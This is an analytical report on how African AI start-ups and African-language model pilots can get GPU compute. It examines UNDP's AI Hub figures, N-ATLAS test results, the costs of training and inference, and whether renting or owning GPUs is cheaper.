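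The organisers offered 120 places. Twenty were for "compute ready" ventures, which already had customers or other evidence of demand and needed GPUs immediately. The other 100 were for "compute curious" ventures, which the UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) describes as early-stage ventures with strong potential but limited readiness. Both groups were to receive cloud or GPU credits, technical mentoring, help with recruitment and introductions to foreign partners. The number of applicants is unclear, but competition for the 20 "compute ready" places was probably strong, since a smaller pilot round in 2024 drew more than 300 applications and ended with 12 finalists.

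Suppose a Ghanaian company with a working model for identifying crop diseases wins one of those 20 places. If it receives cloud credits, it opens an account with Amazon or Microsoft, chooses a machine, uploads its photographs and starts training. The provider deducts the rental price from the credits for as long as the machine is on, even if a bug in the company's code leaves the GPU idle, so a mentor can save a beginner a lot of credits. With credits, the company doesn't have to pay in dollars by card, but it may still have to wait for the newest chips.

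The Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna has nearly 14,000 GPUs, which are custom versions of the A100. To use it, a start-up copies its data to CINECA's storage, writes a short file specifying how many GPUs the job needs and for how long, and joins a queue. When the job finishes, the start-up downloads the improved model. It can use far more GPUs at once this way than any compute node is likely to hold. But each job ends after a set time, so Leonardo is unsuitable for running a public service, and the Ghanaian company would need another machine to answer farmers' requests.

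### What the ventures did with it

In June 2026, three months after the programme ended, UNDP reported that 130 start-ups had used GPUs on Leonardo and cloud services from Microsoft and Amazon. That is more than the number of places, but it is also exactly the number of organisations that the Hub admitted. Africa Solutions Media Hub had earlier listed these as 20 compute-ready ventures, 100 compute-curious ones and 10 infrastructure builders. The match makes UNDP's figure doubtful, because it would mean that every organisation used the compute, including the 100 that the organisers chose partly because they were not ready and the 10 that build infrastructure. It seems more likely that all 130 were entitled to computing time and that a smaller number ran a substantial job.

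The clearest individual case is Crane AI Labs, which works on African languages and on voice services that run without an internet connection. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) calls it the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer, and reports that it "processed Luganda on Leonardo". Luganda is the most widely spoken local language in Uganda. This is good evidence that a small African company can get access to Leonardo and do useful work on it. But "processed" could mean training a speech model, fine-tuning a text model, or running recordings through a finished model, which require very different amounts of computing time. UNDP's announcement doesn't say how many GPU-hours the company used or how much the model improved. Uganda was not among the 14 eligible countries, so the company may have entered by another route, or the Hub may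 have applied its rule flexibly.

Other results are harder to credit to the computing time. Chestify AI Labs has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that helps read chest X-rays, but UNDP does not claim that the company trained the software on the Hub's GPUs. DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company, identifies plant diseases from smartphone photos with about 96% accuracy, according to UNA Boulder's *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*. In June 2026, DeepLeaf signed an agreement with Fondazione Edmund Mach, an Italian agricultural institute that is to help validate its models scientifically. It would be sensible to wait for those results before relying on the 96% figure.

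That agreement was one of seven the Hub announced in Bologna. IRIS Africa, for example, signed with the Africa Compute Fund to expand access to AI infrastructure, and with Chestify and Crane to help them reach more users. Another company expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones and laptops for offline voice services. Such partnerships may well be more valuable to a start-up than six months of GPU time, particularly if they bring customers. But they are a poor measure of how much compute the Hub delivered, and UNDP's announcement does not cover whether any venture paid for its own GPUs after March.

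### The 1.5 million GPU-hours

The only totals for the Hub's compute come from UNA Boulder, a United Nations Association chapter in Colorado, which writes that the Hub reports having mobilised more than $3 million in compute credits and made 1.5 million GPU-hours available. Neither figure appears in UNDP's announcements of the Hub's launch and first-year results, or in any other public UNDP document found so far. UNA Boulder had been talking to the Hub's director and staff about bringing African founders to Colorado, so it may have got the numbers from them. The figures are plausible but second-hand, and UNA Boulder was promoting a visit by the Hub's start-ups.

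Supplying 1.5 million GPU-hours would take about 171 GPUs running continuously for a year, or about 340 for the six months of the Accelerator. Leonardo could supply all of it in four and a half days. It would still be a lot for the start-ups. Divided equally among 120 ventures, it comes to 12,500 GPU-hours each, enough to run an eight-GPU server continuously for 65 days. The total is also more than a fifth of the Green Compute Coalition's 7 million hours.

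It is unclear whether the credits and the hours are separate contributions. Dividing $3 million by 1.5 million hours gives exactly $2 an hour, a typical low price for renting an A100. Someone may have calculated one number from the other, in which case adding them would count the same compute twice. Or the hours may be on Leonardo and the credits with Microsoft and Amazon. The credits would then pay for about 410,000 more H100 hours at the world average price of $7.32 an hour. Divided among the 120 ventures, the credits would come to $25,000 each.

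The more important distinction is between hours available, which a provider has promised, and hours used, which a start-up has spent running jobs. Allocations usually expire, and a small team might not use its share in time, for example because its data isn't ready, its only engineer leaves, or it spends the first two months learning how the queue works. If half of the ventures used a tenth of their allocation and the other half used all of it, the total would be 825,000 hours, and the Hub could still truthfully report 1.5 million available. CINECA and the cloud companies record every GPU-hour for scheduling and billing, so UNDP could presumably easily obtain and publish the number of hours used. That would be far more informative than the number offered.

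### The route in the GSMA agreement

Tanner's account of the GSMA agreement names only timbuktoo. The AI Hub, Leonardo and the Compute Accelerator don't appear there or in the other coverage, and nothing published so far connects them with the priority pilots. A pilot therefore can't count on the Hub's 1.5 million hours, even if some are left.

The two programmes are close enough that UNDP could connect them. Three days after the signing, the Hub's director, Keyzom Ngodup Massally, led a delegation from UNDP's Africa bureau, which runs timbuktoo, to talks with the African Development Bank on the AI 10 Billion Initiative. A sensible arrangement would be to train a pilot's model on Leonardo and then test it on a compute node near its users.

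Without the Hub, access to computing power depends largely on where the nodes are. Of the five countries in the GSMA's ATLAS Umoja AI programme, Benin, Nigeria and Togo have UniPods, and Kenya has a timbuktoo hub and one of the solar-hybrid systems. Namibia does not appear in UNDP's announcements of any of these, so a Namibian pilot would probably have to use a node in another country over the internet, much as it would use a rented GPU in Europe.

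## The African-language projects and how much computing they need

The most likely candidates for the partnership's computing power are the African-language models that the GSMA and its members have been working on since October 2025. UNDP and the GSMA have not publicly named any of these as a priority pilot. Nigeria's N-ATLAS is the best guide to what a pilot might need, because it is the only one with a published size, base model and test results. Its final training run probably used no more than a few hundred dollars' worth of GPU time.

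### The GSMA's language collaboration

The collaboration began in Kigali with six mobile operators (Airtel, Axian Telecom, Ethio Telecom, MTN, Orange and Vodacom) and several organisations already working on African-language AI, including Lelapa AI and Awarri, the Nigerian company behind N-ATLAS. The partners planned working groups on data, compute, talent and policy. By December 2025 the GSMA had moved policy into a group on innovation and markets, according to GSMA's *The African AI Languages Model Project* (2025), and the compute group was to look at inference as well as training. The same page lists commercial models as something "to be researched but not discussed as part of workstreams". Competition law may be the reason, since the operators are rivals in many countries, but the restriction left the groups unable to settle how a finished model would cover its costs.

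Before the launch, the GSMA and its African members carried out a feasibility study. They concluded that African-led language models were "technically feasible and economically viable", provided that companies, governments and researchers worked together. Few people would dispute that the models were technically feasible, because N-ATLAS already existed. Economic viability is a much stronger claim, and outsiders can't check it because the GSMA's announcement gives no model sizes, costs or expected income, and the study does not appear to be public.

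The first results were due at the MWC Barcelona trade fair in March 2026. The session listing, *Accelerating scalable, relevant, and inclusive AI language models For Africa* (MWC Barcelona, 2026), advertised live demonstrations of Pan-African, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa/Bantu models. The Swahili model got most of the attention. It is a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. *AXIAN Telecom Showcases First Swahili-Native Reasoning AI at MWC Barcelona 2026* (TechAfrica News, 2026) reports that the model takes these steps in Swahili instead of translating from English. The model can also search the web and produce business plans and spreadsheets.

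The GSMA developed the model with MeetKai Zambia, according to Tech-ish's *GSMA launches Swahili AI reasoning model at MWC 2026* (2026). None of the coverage gives its size, its base model or any test scores. MeetKai specialises in "post training optimisation" (Developing Telecoms, 2026), which means improving models after their main training, so it probably adapted an existing model. Techpoint Africa's *New GSMA report shows how Africa’s top mobile operators are building AI* calls the Swahili model "already live", but a demonstration at a trade fair does not show that anyone uses it regularly.

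In April, the GSMA and the AI company Pleias followed with a smaller release, CommonLingua, which identifies the language of a text. Developers need this to pick out, say, the Wolof pages from a large collection of web text. CommonLingua covers 334 languages, 61 of them African, and has only two million parameters, the internal values set during training (ITWeb's *GSMA, Pleias seek to close African language gap in AI* (2026)). A model that small runs comfortably on a laptop, so at least one useful project of the collaboration hardly needs GPUs once it is trained.

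The GSMA has since moved the project's activities to ATLAS Umoja AI, the programme it launched with five governments in July 2026. Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha are also partners. They plan to share expertise, datasets and good practice, and to complement national AI programmes, according to GSMA (2026). The announcement does not describe a model, a test result or a compute budget. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, presented the programme as the continental successor to N-ATLAS. N-ATLAS is currently the only part of the programme that outsiders can measure.

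### What N-ATLAS is and how well it works

Awarri and the Nigerian government released N-ATLAS in September 2025. It consists of a text model and four speech-recognition models, one each for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The text model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM* puts the training data at about 392 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The data consisted of about 200,000 examples in each of the three Nigerian languages and 318,000 in English.

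Much of this text came from existing datasets. Awarri also used Google Translate and OpenAI's models to translate material, which people then checked, and generated further examples from Nigerian news sites. Thousands of Nigerians recorded speech samples through a website Awarri built for the purpose, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025).

Awarri asked people to rate the text model's answers. Two months after the release, Hugging Face's independent evaluation *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) compared the model with Llama-3 8B Instruct, Meta's own version for following instructions. It covered seven kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension.

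| Language | Awarri's raters (out of 5) | Llama-3 8B Instruct (out of 100) | N-ATLAS (out of 100) | N-ATLAS, given worked examples first (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the gains of 11 to 15 points in the Nigerian languages probably overstate how much of each language the model learned. In English reading comprehension, Llama scored 30.8 and N-ATLAS 68.4. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25. Llama-3 can certainly read English better than its score suggests, so the test format presumably lowered its result. If so, part of N-ATLAS's gain in the other languages may also come from handling the format better.

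The results also vary widely by task. Llama scored 41.5% at sorting Hausa news by topic, and N-ATLAS improved this to 71.8%, which could be good enough to route customers' messages to the right department. N-ATLAS scored 39.4% at judging whether one Yoruba sentence follows from another, which is too low for a health service to rely on, since guessing would score about 33%.

Awarri's raters scored Yoruba far below Igbo, but the two languages scored almost the same on the outside tests. The Hausa ratings come from only 140 evaluations. They average a perfect 5 for usefulness but 1.11 for "bias/fairness", with no explanation of whether a low score means more bias or less. Evidence like this makes it hard to decide what to improve.

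A pilot can use N-ATLAS under its free licence only if it has no more than 1,000 active users in any 30 days. A larger service needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the government.

### The cost of training

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

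Suppose a team fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens. These are round numbers, not the plan of any project above.

6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraflops). Real training runs are slower, partly because the chip spends time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, which a competent team can reasonably expect, one H100 would take about 340 hours. That would cost about $1,000 at $3 an hour, or $4,600 at the $13.55 that Rees reported for rentals inside Africa. Eight GPUs working well together would finish in under two days for about the same money.

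N-ATLAS used about one twenty-fifth as many tokens. By the same rule, one pass through its data would take around 13 hours and cost $40. Awarri may have gone through the data several times, and its hardware may have been slower, but even ten times as much computing would cost $400.

Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, while a standard H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes. Awarri used a variant that compresses part of this data. A team can also spread the model over several GPUs or adjust only a small fraction of the parameters.

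Training a model from scratch takes much more computing power. Meta trained Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much data would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $3 an hour. Those hours are a third of all the GPU-hours that UNDP's AI Hub reportedly made available. No African language has anywhere near 15 trillion tokens of text, so most of the data would have to be in English and other languages with much more text. The team would therefore be paying mostly to repeat work that Meta and others have already done.

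### The cost of answering users

Running the finished model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, because the parameters no longer need adjusting. Suppose a million people each exchange 5,000 tokens a day with the model.

2 × 8 billion × 5,000 × 1 million = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

GPUs usually run further below their peak speed in inference than in training, because generating each new token requires reading the whole model from memory. At 10% of peak, the service would need about 225 GPU-hours a day, or nine to ten H100s running around the clock. In two days it would use more computing time than the whole fine-tuning run did. Over a year it would use about 82,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $246,000 at $3 an hour.

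That is a large bill for a start-up but only about 25 cents a year per user. A mobile operator could plausibly absorb the cost or add it to a subscription.

The cost per user is much higher in a small pilot. A thousand users with the same habits would need less than 15 minutes of GPU time a day, but the GPU has to stay on because they expect an answer whenever they ask. Keeping one H100 on all year costs about $26,000, or $26 per user. Such a pilot would do better with a cheaper chip, since the finished model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Several pilots could also share one machine, which would be a good use for a small compute node if UNDP allowed it.

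Both sums leave out some of the costs of a real project. Teams rarely get a model right the first time, because some runs crash, others produce a model worse than the one they started from, and developers need to try different mixtures of data. If our imaginary team made twenty full-size runs to get one good model, it would spend $20,000 instead of $1,000. Twenty is probably a high estimate, since most teams would do much of this testing on smaller models or samples of the data. Even so, $20,000 would cover only a month of inference for the million users.

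The inference bill could grow further. A phone service needs additional models to turn speech into text and text back into speech. If demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, the service needs 28 GPUs then, and must either rent the extra ones by the hour or leave them idle for much of the day. A reasoning model like the Swahili one generates many tokens that the user never sees, which could multiply the computing several times over. Llama's vocabulary also suits English better than most African languages, so a Yoruba sentence usually breaks into more tokens than its English translation and takes more computing to process.

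A real pilot could also need fewer GPUs, since its users might exchange far fewer than 5,000 tokens a day and better software could let the GPUs run above 10% of their peak. The estimate of nine or ten GPUs could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. But for any popular service, inference will have used more computing than fine-tuning within weeks at most.

### Whether compute is what holds the projects back

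For many African languages, developers run out of text long before they run out of GPUs. Less than 0.1% of online resources are in African languages, against 53% in English, according to the GSMA. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in African languages, found the weakest results in languages such as Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which each had under 50 million characters of available text. At two or three characters per token, that is about 20 million tokens. One H100 could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on all of it in about 40 minutes, for $2. A thousand more GPU-hours would let a team train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefits would shrink rapidly.

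Awarri's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, takes this view. "Data is the heart of every model", he told TechCabal, and the company began by building its website for collecting recordings. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, in *Where Are We?*, trace the shortage of data to government policies that have long favoured foreign languages, and find that the resulting differences in data directly affect how well models work in each language. Collecting more data is slow. Google and several African universities took three years to produce WAXAL, a free collection of speech in 27 languages released in February 2026.

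The best argument that compute is the main obstacle starts with what the people doing the work can afford. A thousand dollars is little to a mobile operator, but it is half of Kenya's yearly GDP per person, and a student on Google Colab can't pay for one full-size run, let alone twenty. Compute can also make up for some of the missing data. Other companies' models, running on GPUs, produced Awarri's translated and generated examples, and a team could use speech recognition to turn radio archives into text. Testing takes computing time too. The evaluators of N-ATLAS chose a shortened set of tests because the full set would have required hundreds of runs.

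Some organisations also cannot use cheap GPUs abroad because they have to keep data on their own premises, so they must buy their own. This can affect organisations in banking, government, healthcare and insurance. An Egyptian expert interviewed for GSMA's *Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026) called the lack of infrastructure "the main barrier" to AI in these sectors. The report's first recommendation is to build ten regional compute centres by 2030 and give at least 5,000 developers a year subsidised access to GPUs.

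The same report makes a good case that people who can test models are scarcer still. Experts surveyed for it rated seven groups of skills by importance and availability. Evaluation and quality assurance was the least available, at 1.9 out of 5, and the only group the report classed as a high-priority gap across the continent. It made up 14% of the demand in AI job advertisements but under 1% of African AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The GitHub figure probably overstates the shortage, because developers often keep their tests inside a larger project. But N-ATLAS's contradictory Yoruba results are what one would expect from such a shortage.

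Experienced engineers are also hard to keep. The Egyptian interviewees described too many junior developers and too few senior ones, because senior developers can move to Europe or the Gulf or work remotely for foreign salaries. Asked for the biggest barrier to developing AI talent, five of eleven respondents chose weak links between universities and industry, four chose a lack of funding for learners, and none chose compute. This is only weak evidence against the importance of compute, because there were few respondents and the question was about training people, not models.

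The GSMA's collaboration has begun work on evaluation. In March 2026 it launched a competition with Zindi to produce a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for harmful answers. Techpoint Africa writes that the benchmark covers more than 2,000 African languages, which is hard to believe because that is roughly every language on the continent, and even CommonLingua can recognise only 61 of them.

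Compute does not look like the main obstacle to adapting a text model for a widely used language such as Hausa or Swahili. A company with a few thousand dollars can buy enough compute for a serious attempt, and will probably have more trouble finding good data and people to check the answers. For Ewe or Luganda, data is the more obvious problem. Compute matters most to students and other developers without money, to organisations that can't send their data abroad, and to any project that succeeds and has to serve a million users. A priority pilot would therefore benefit much more from GPU-hours it could use for inference than from a grant for training alone.

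### Whether Africa needs separate language models

A team that wants to offer a service in Swahili can also use another company's general model without training anything. Whether this is good enough depends on the language and the task. The best-known test results come from Ojo and colleagues' *AfroBench* (2023), which tests models in 64 African languages on 15 kinds of task. Shikwambane (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?*, uses it to argue that uneven data still leaves many languages behind and that Africa needs small, efficient models. Lelapa AI, which published that article and helped develop AfroBench, has an interest in the conclusion. General models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the gap in the original scores is a poor measure of today's best models.

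*IrokoBench* found that closed commercial models generally did better in African languages than open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even the commercial models did much worse in these languages than in English. If closed models are still ahead, a local model's strongest competitor may be a foreign company's chatbot, and beating an old open model like Llama-3 is only weak evidence that the local model is competitive.

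Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* tested models on questions from Swahili school exams in 2026. Google's Gemma, a general open model, beat AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, in six of the eight school grades. AfriqueQwen did better in Standard 3 and Standard 5, though the Standard 3 result rests on only 66 questions. Among models of around 4 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 35% to 50%, so the choice of model mattered a good deal even at the same size. The results suggest that adapting a model for African languages does not guarantee that it will beat a good general one. They do not show how the largest commercial models would perform, and they may not hold for other African languages, most of which have far less text than Swahili.

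N-ATLAS may have a similar problem. Llama-3 was 17 months old when Awarri released its fine-tuned version, and a newer general model might match N-ATLAS in Hausa without any fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, which would need little computing power. A pilot team ought to compare the models on its own task before requesting training time.

Developers still have good reasons to adapt an open model. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' records in the country, while most commercial models only run in their owner's data centres. A small model can work offline on a phone, and a foreign company can't withdraw it or raise its price. Local developers may also notice mistakes that a general test misses. One expert interviewed for the GSMA's talent report described a model translating an African idiom word for word into nonsense.

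The case for building a new African model from scratch is much weaker, at least for small teams, because general models improve so quickly that the new model could be out of date within a year or two. Data and tests stay useful for longer, because a team with good Hausa text and a way to check the answers can repeat the fine-tuning whenever a better open model appears. In our example, that would take one GPU about two weeks.

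## Renting computing power or building it in Africa

A pilot that needs one GPU for two weeks can rent it from a company in Europe or the United States for about $1,000. Choosing between renting and building is harder for a service that needs ten GPUs around the clock or has to keep its data in the country. Such a service can now also rent modern GPUs in Africa, mostly in South Africa, though companies have announced far more capacity than they have running. UNDP and some governments also want "sovereign compute", meaning machines under the legal and practical control of the country that uses them. Owning GPUs rarely saves money unless they are busy much of the time, so the case for owning them depends largely on what the owner needs to control.

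### GPUs a pilot could rent now

Overseas clouds offer the most choice and the lowest prices. In the December 2025 prices that Manouan and colleagues collected, an H100 cost $3.90 an hour at Amazon, $6.98 at Microsoft and around $10 at Oracle, compared with $2 to $3 at the specialist companies. Older A100s ranged from 67 cents to $4 an hour. With many of the cheapest offers, the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. A team fine-tuning a model can tolerate these interruptions if it saves its progress often, but an advice line for farmers needs to stay running. The biggest cloud companies also charge customers for moving data out, which can add 20% to 40% to a monthly bill.

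Start-ups in UNDP's AI Hub may get free overseas compute. At the Nairobi AI Forum in 2026, Italy's ambassador to Kenya spoke of "1.5 million GPU hours distributed with Cineca and credits from AWS and Microsoft", according to SUFE's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*. This figure matches the total UNA Boulder reported, and the wording suggests the hours were on the Leonardo supercomputer and the credits were additional.

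Until recently, Amazon's and Microsoft's only African cloud data centres were in South Africa, which has 64 data centres of all kinds, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). A pilot project in Johannesburg can use the two companies' clouds with little delay, but those clouds may not offer the newest GPUs.

The largest African supplier is probably Cassava Technologies, which calls its GPU data centres "AI factories". Cassava received more than 3,000 Nvidia GPUs at a South African site in June 2025, according to CIO Africa's *Inside Africa’s Push To Bring The AI Era Home*. It began renting them out that November, according to TechAfrica News' *Cassava Technologies Launches Africa’s First GPU-as-a-Service, Strengthening AI Sovereignty* (2025). The Rockefeller Foundation is working with Cassava to bring the service to African non-profits. None of this coverage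 gives an hourly price. If 3,000 of the GPUs are running around the clock, they could supply the Green Compute Coalition's 7 million GPU-hours in 97 days. Africa may therefore already have enough GPUs for its start-ups and researchers to train models on, and the main problem for these users may be paying for them.

Smaller companies have also entered the market. HostAfrica rents out servers with Nvidia RTX PRO cards in South Africa and doesn't bill in dollars or euros, according to a company release on Zawya. These professional graphics cards aren't Nvidia's top data-centre chips, but they should be good enough to run an 8-billion-parameter model for users. HostAfrica promises a delay of under 5 milliseconds around Johannesburg and 20 to Cape Town.

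In Nigeria, AI BRIDGE, a project to reduce gender bias in African-language data, rented locally hosted GPUs from AGH Cloud. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026), the project reported paying about 30% less than the alternatives it had considered, and it avoided queues of several weeks. The computing time for its training task also fell from 30 days to 18 hours. Local hosting can't make a GPU 40 times faster, so the project must have switched to better GPUs or used more of them.

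At 30% below Microsoft's price, an hour on an H100 would cost about $4.90. That is still more than the overseas specialists charge, but far below the African average of $13.55 that Rees reported, so it is worth asking several local suppliers for a quote. Alex Tsado, who co-authored the 5% estimate, founded the company behind AGH Cloud, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Announced capacity

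In August 2026, the Johannesburg cloud provider Stratos Lab and three partners said they had begun installing more than 400 GPUs in 50 servers at a South African data centre. Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) notes that this is more concrete than most such announcements because the partners named the chip, the equipment supplier and the host company. They did not give an opening date. They list both training and inference among the intended uses on the AI Expo Africa website, and inference would suit a pilot with real users.

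The partners claim a total speed of 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 billion billion operations a second, but don't specify the precision of the numbers used. Manouan and colleagues put one server of this type at 72 to 144 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), so 50 servers reach 7.2 exaflops only at the top of that range. That top speed is for low-precision, 4-bit numbers, which some models can use for inference. Training usually needs more precise numbers and would run at half that speed or less.

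Still, 400 GPUs running all year would supply 3.5 million GPU-hours, half of the coalition's three-year estimate. Tech.Africa reasonably suggests judging the project by how much of this computing time African customers buy, since the owners could also sell it abroad. Electricity supply looks manageable, since the GPUs, at 1,200 watts each, would need about half a megawatt before cooling, and Digital Parks Africa, the host, lists 24 megawatts at its only site. Cooling such tightly packed machines may be harder.

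MTN, a member of the GSMA's language collaboration, could supply the GSMA with GPUs directly. It has been negotiating with American and European partners to build AI data centres and rent out the capacity, according to TeckNexus' *African AI Data Centres*. The first site, in Nigeria, was already under construction at a reported cost of $240 million. Donating the use of a few GPUs there to the priority pilots would be a small expense by comparison, but neither MTN nor the GSMA has announced such a donation.

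In another venture, the African company Amini joined the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and the French computer maker Bull in May 2026 to supply data centres that governments, banks, operators and energy companies would buy and run themselves. This is unlikely to help a small pilot directly, because the pilot would benefit only if one of those buyers shared its machines. ITWeb Africa's *Sovereign AI data centres to launch in Africa* describes each partner's role but gives no sites or capacity.

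Announced dates for new computing sites in Africa are unreliable. In September 2025, Cassava planned to expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria within twelve months, but CIO Africa describes the programme as taking three to four years. In Uganda, developers planned to open the first phase of a 100-megawatt site beside the Karuma hydropower station in the second half of 2026. It is unclear whether any of these sites is operating. Microsoft and G42's large Kenyan project got as much publicity as any of them and did not go ahead. A pilot due to start in 2027 should therefore be planned around machines that customers can already use.

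### The Africa Compute Tracker

Universities and public institutes also own GPUs. To count them, Manouan and colleagues built the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map of machines faster than 0.2 petaflops. They collected public information from manufacturers, academic papers, government records and industry partnerships. The map shows the best type of GPU and the highest capacity they found in each country. Anyone can report a missing machine through a form.

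They had found little by September 2025. Their paper lists the following public machines with GPUs:

| Country | Machine | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | DGX A100 server | 8 A100s |
| Morocco | Toubkal | about 20 A100s and 12 H100s |
| South Africa | Lengau | 36 V100s |
| Senegal | Taouey | 48 V100s |
| Côte d'Ivoire | unnamed | 24 K80s |

This comes to about 148 GPUs, fewer than half as many as Stratos Lab is installing in one building. Most are old: Nvidia introduced the V100's design in 2017 and the K80's in 2012. Africa has up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, but most of them run on ordinary processors and do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Old machines can still be useful, such as Taouey, which researchers have used for work on Senegal's local languages.

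The performance figures are less reliable than the counts. Manouan and colleagues compare Toubkal, at 3.15 petaflops before its upgrade, to a single eight-GPU A100 server, which reaches 5 petaflops. But supercomputer rankings measure calculations on 64-bit numbers, while the server's figure is for 16-bit numbers, which take much less work, so the comparison understates Toubkal's performance. The Ivorian figure of 323 teraflops also looks wrong. At the paper's own 5.6 teraflops per GPU, 24 GPUs would reach only 134 teraflops, which is below the tracker's threshold.

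The tracker also omits unpublicised private machines, sites under construction and chips from companies other than Nvidia, so a country that is blank on the map may still have GPUs. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that the continent has roughly 15,000 GPUs, about as many as Leonardo. Cassava's first delivery, Stratos Lab's order and the public machines add up to only about 3,500. The rest may belong to companies that don't advertise them, or the estimate may include GPUs that haven't arrived yet.

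The map covers capacity but not access, so a start-up would still have to ask each institution whether outsiders can use its machine. The University of Cape Town and the Mozilla Foundation are working on shared computing for African AI research through the African Compute Initiative. The initiative held its first workshop in May 2026. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, describes the workshop as a working session to help design the project, not a launch.

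### What an owned GPU costs

The cost of an owned GPU depends on how many hours of useful work it does:

cost per useful hour = yearly cost ÷ (8,760 × share of hours used)

The yearly cost of owning a GPU is its purchase price divided by its years of service, plus its running costs. Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 installed, lasts four years and needs $5,000 a year for electricity, repairs and staff. Its yearly cost is $17,500. Each useful hour costs about $2.50 if the GPU is in use for 80% of the 8,760 hours in a year, and about $10 if it is in use for 20% of them.

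The $50,000 figure is invented but realistic. Manouan and colleagues price a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $500,000, or $37,500 to $62,500 per GPU. Cassava's programme costs about $720 million for up to 12,000 GPUs, or at least $60,000 per GPU, which presumably includes buildings and power equipment.

The other assumptions are easier to get wrong. If newer chips make the GPU obsolete after two years, a useful hour at 80% use costs $4.28. A loan at 20% interest, repaid evenly over the four years, would add about $5,000 a year and raise the original $2.50 to $3.21. Staff can cost more than either. Manouan and colleagues budget at least $120,000 a year for people to manage the machines, which adds $15,000 a year per GPU for one eight-GPU server, or $1,500 for ten such servers. That looks closer to an American salary than an African one, so a local owner might pay far less, but staff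 would still cost more per GPU in a small installation.

Over three years, Manouan and colleagues expect an eight-H100 server to cost $800,000 to $1 million in all. They conclude that buying beats renting only if the server is in use more than 60% to 70% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on the rental price. Dividing their total by the server's 210,240 GPU-hours gives these results:

| Alternative | Rental price per H100-hour | Use needed for buying to be cheaper |
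|---|---|---|
| Overseas specialist | $3.00 | impossible, even at 100% |
| Amazon | $3.90 | at least 98% |
| World average, May 2026 | $7.32 | 52% to 65% |
| African average, May 2026 | $13.55 | 28% to 35% |

Buying a server makes the most financial sense for organisations with the fewest choices about where to rent. A hospital that has to keep patients' records in the country, for example, may have to pay close to the African price, and a server would then pay for itself if it were in use a little over a third of the time. A project that can send its data anywhere should rent from a specialist.

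### Keeping the machine busy

A single researcher will find it hard to keep a GPU busy for a third of the year. Using it for 40 hours a week keeps it busy only 24% of the time. If eight people share a machine through a scheduling program, their jobs can run one after another through the night and the weekend. According to the World Economic Forum, Tunisia's leading incubator shared one GPU system among eight start-ups, which then attracted new investment. The companies may have attracted investors for other reasons, but sharing one system was clearly a better use of the money than buying eight.

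Demand also comes in bursts. Manouan and colleagues based their cost comparison on a month-long competition to build speech recognition for Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. One track allowed each team 300 GPU-hours, which an eight-GPU server can supply in about a day and a half. The server would then sit idle unless another project used it.

Repairs and electricity supply limit how many hours a server can run, regardless of demand. A server that waits six weeks for a part from abroad loses 12% of the year, and one with power for only eight hours a day can be used at most 33% of the time. These losses multiply. If the power is on 90% of the time, the machine works for 88% of that time, and users fill 70% of the remaining hours, the GPU does useful work about 55% of the time. In the $50,000 example, each useful hour then costs $3.60 instead of $2.50. A spare power supply or a good job queue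 may therefore save more money than a discount on the chips.

UNDP's 2026 publication *Local AI compute infrastructure in Africa* covers six "country-hosted deployments" of machines of this kind. Its subtitle mentions lessons on "governance and effective use", which are sensible subjects given how much the cost depends on use. UNDP's announcements about timbuktoo do not name the six sites or give their equipment or hours of use. It is unclear whether any of the sites is a timbuktoo AI Compute Node, or whether they are in the six countries with UNDP's solar-hybrid systems.

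Some nodes may already be running. According to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, UNDP has launched them in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa on small renewable grids, but UNDP's own article of December 2025 describes them as still being set up. The paper's passage on the nodes also describes the abandoned Microsoft–G42 data centre as under development, so it would be wise to check with UNDP before planning a pilot around a node in any of the three countries.

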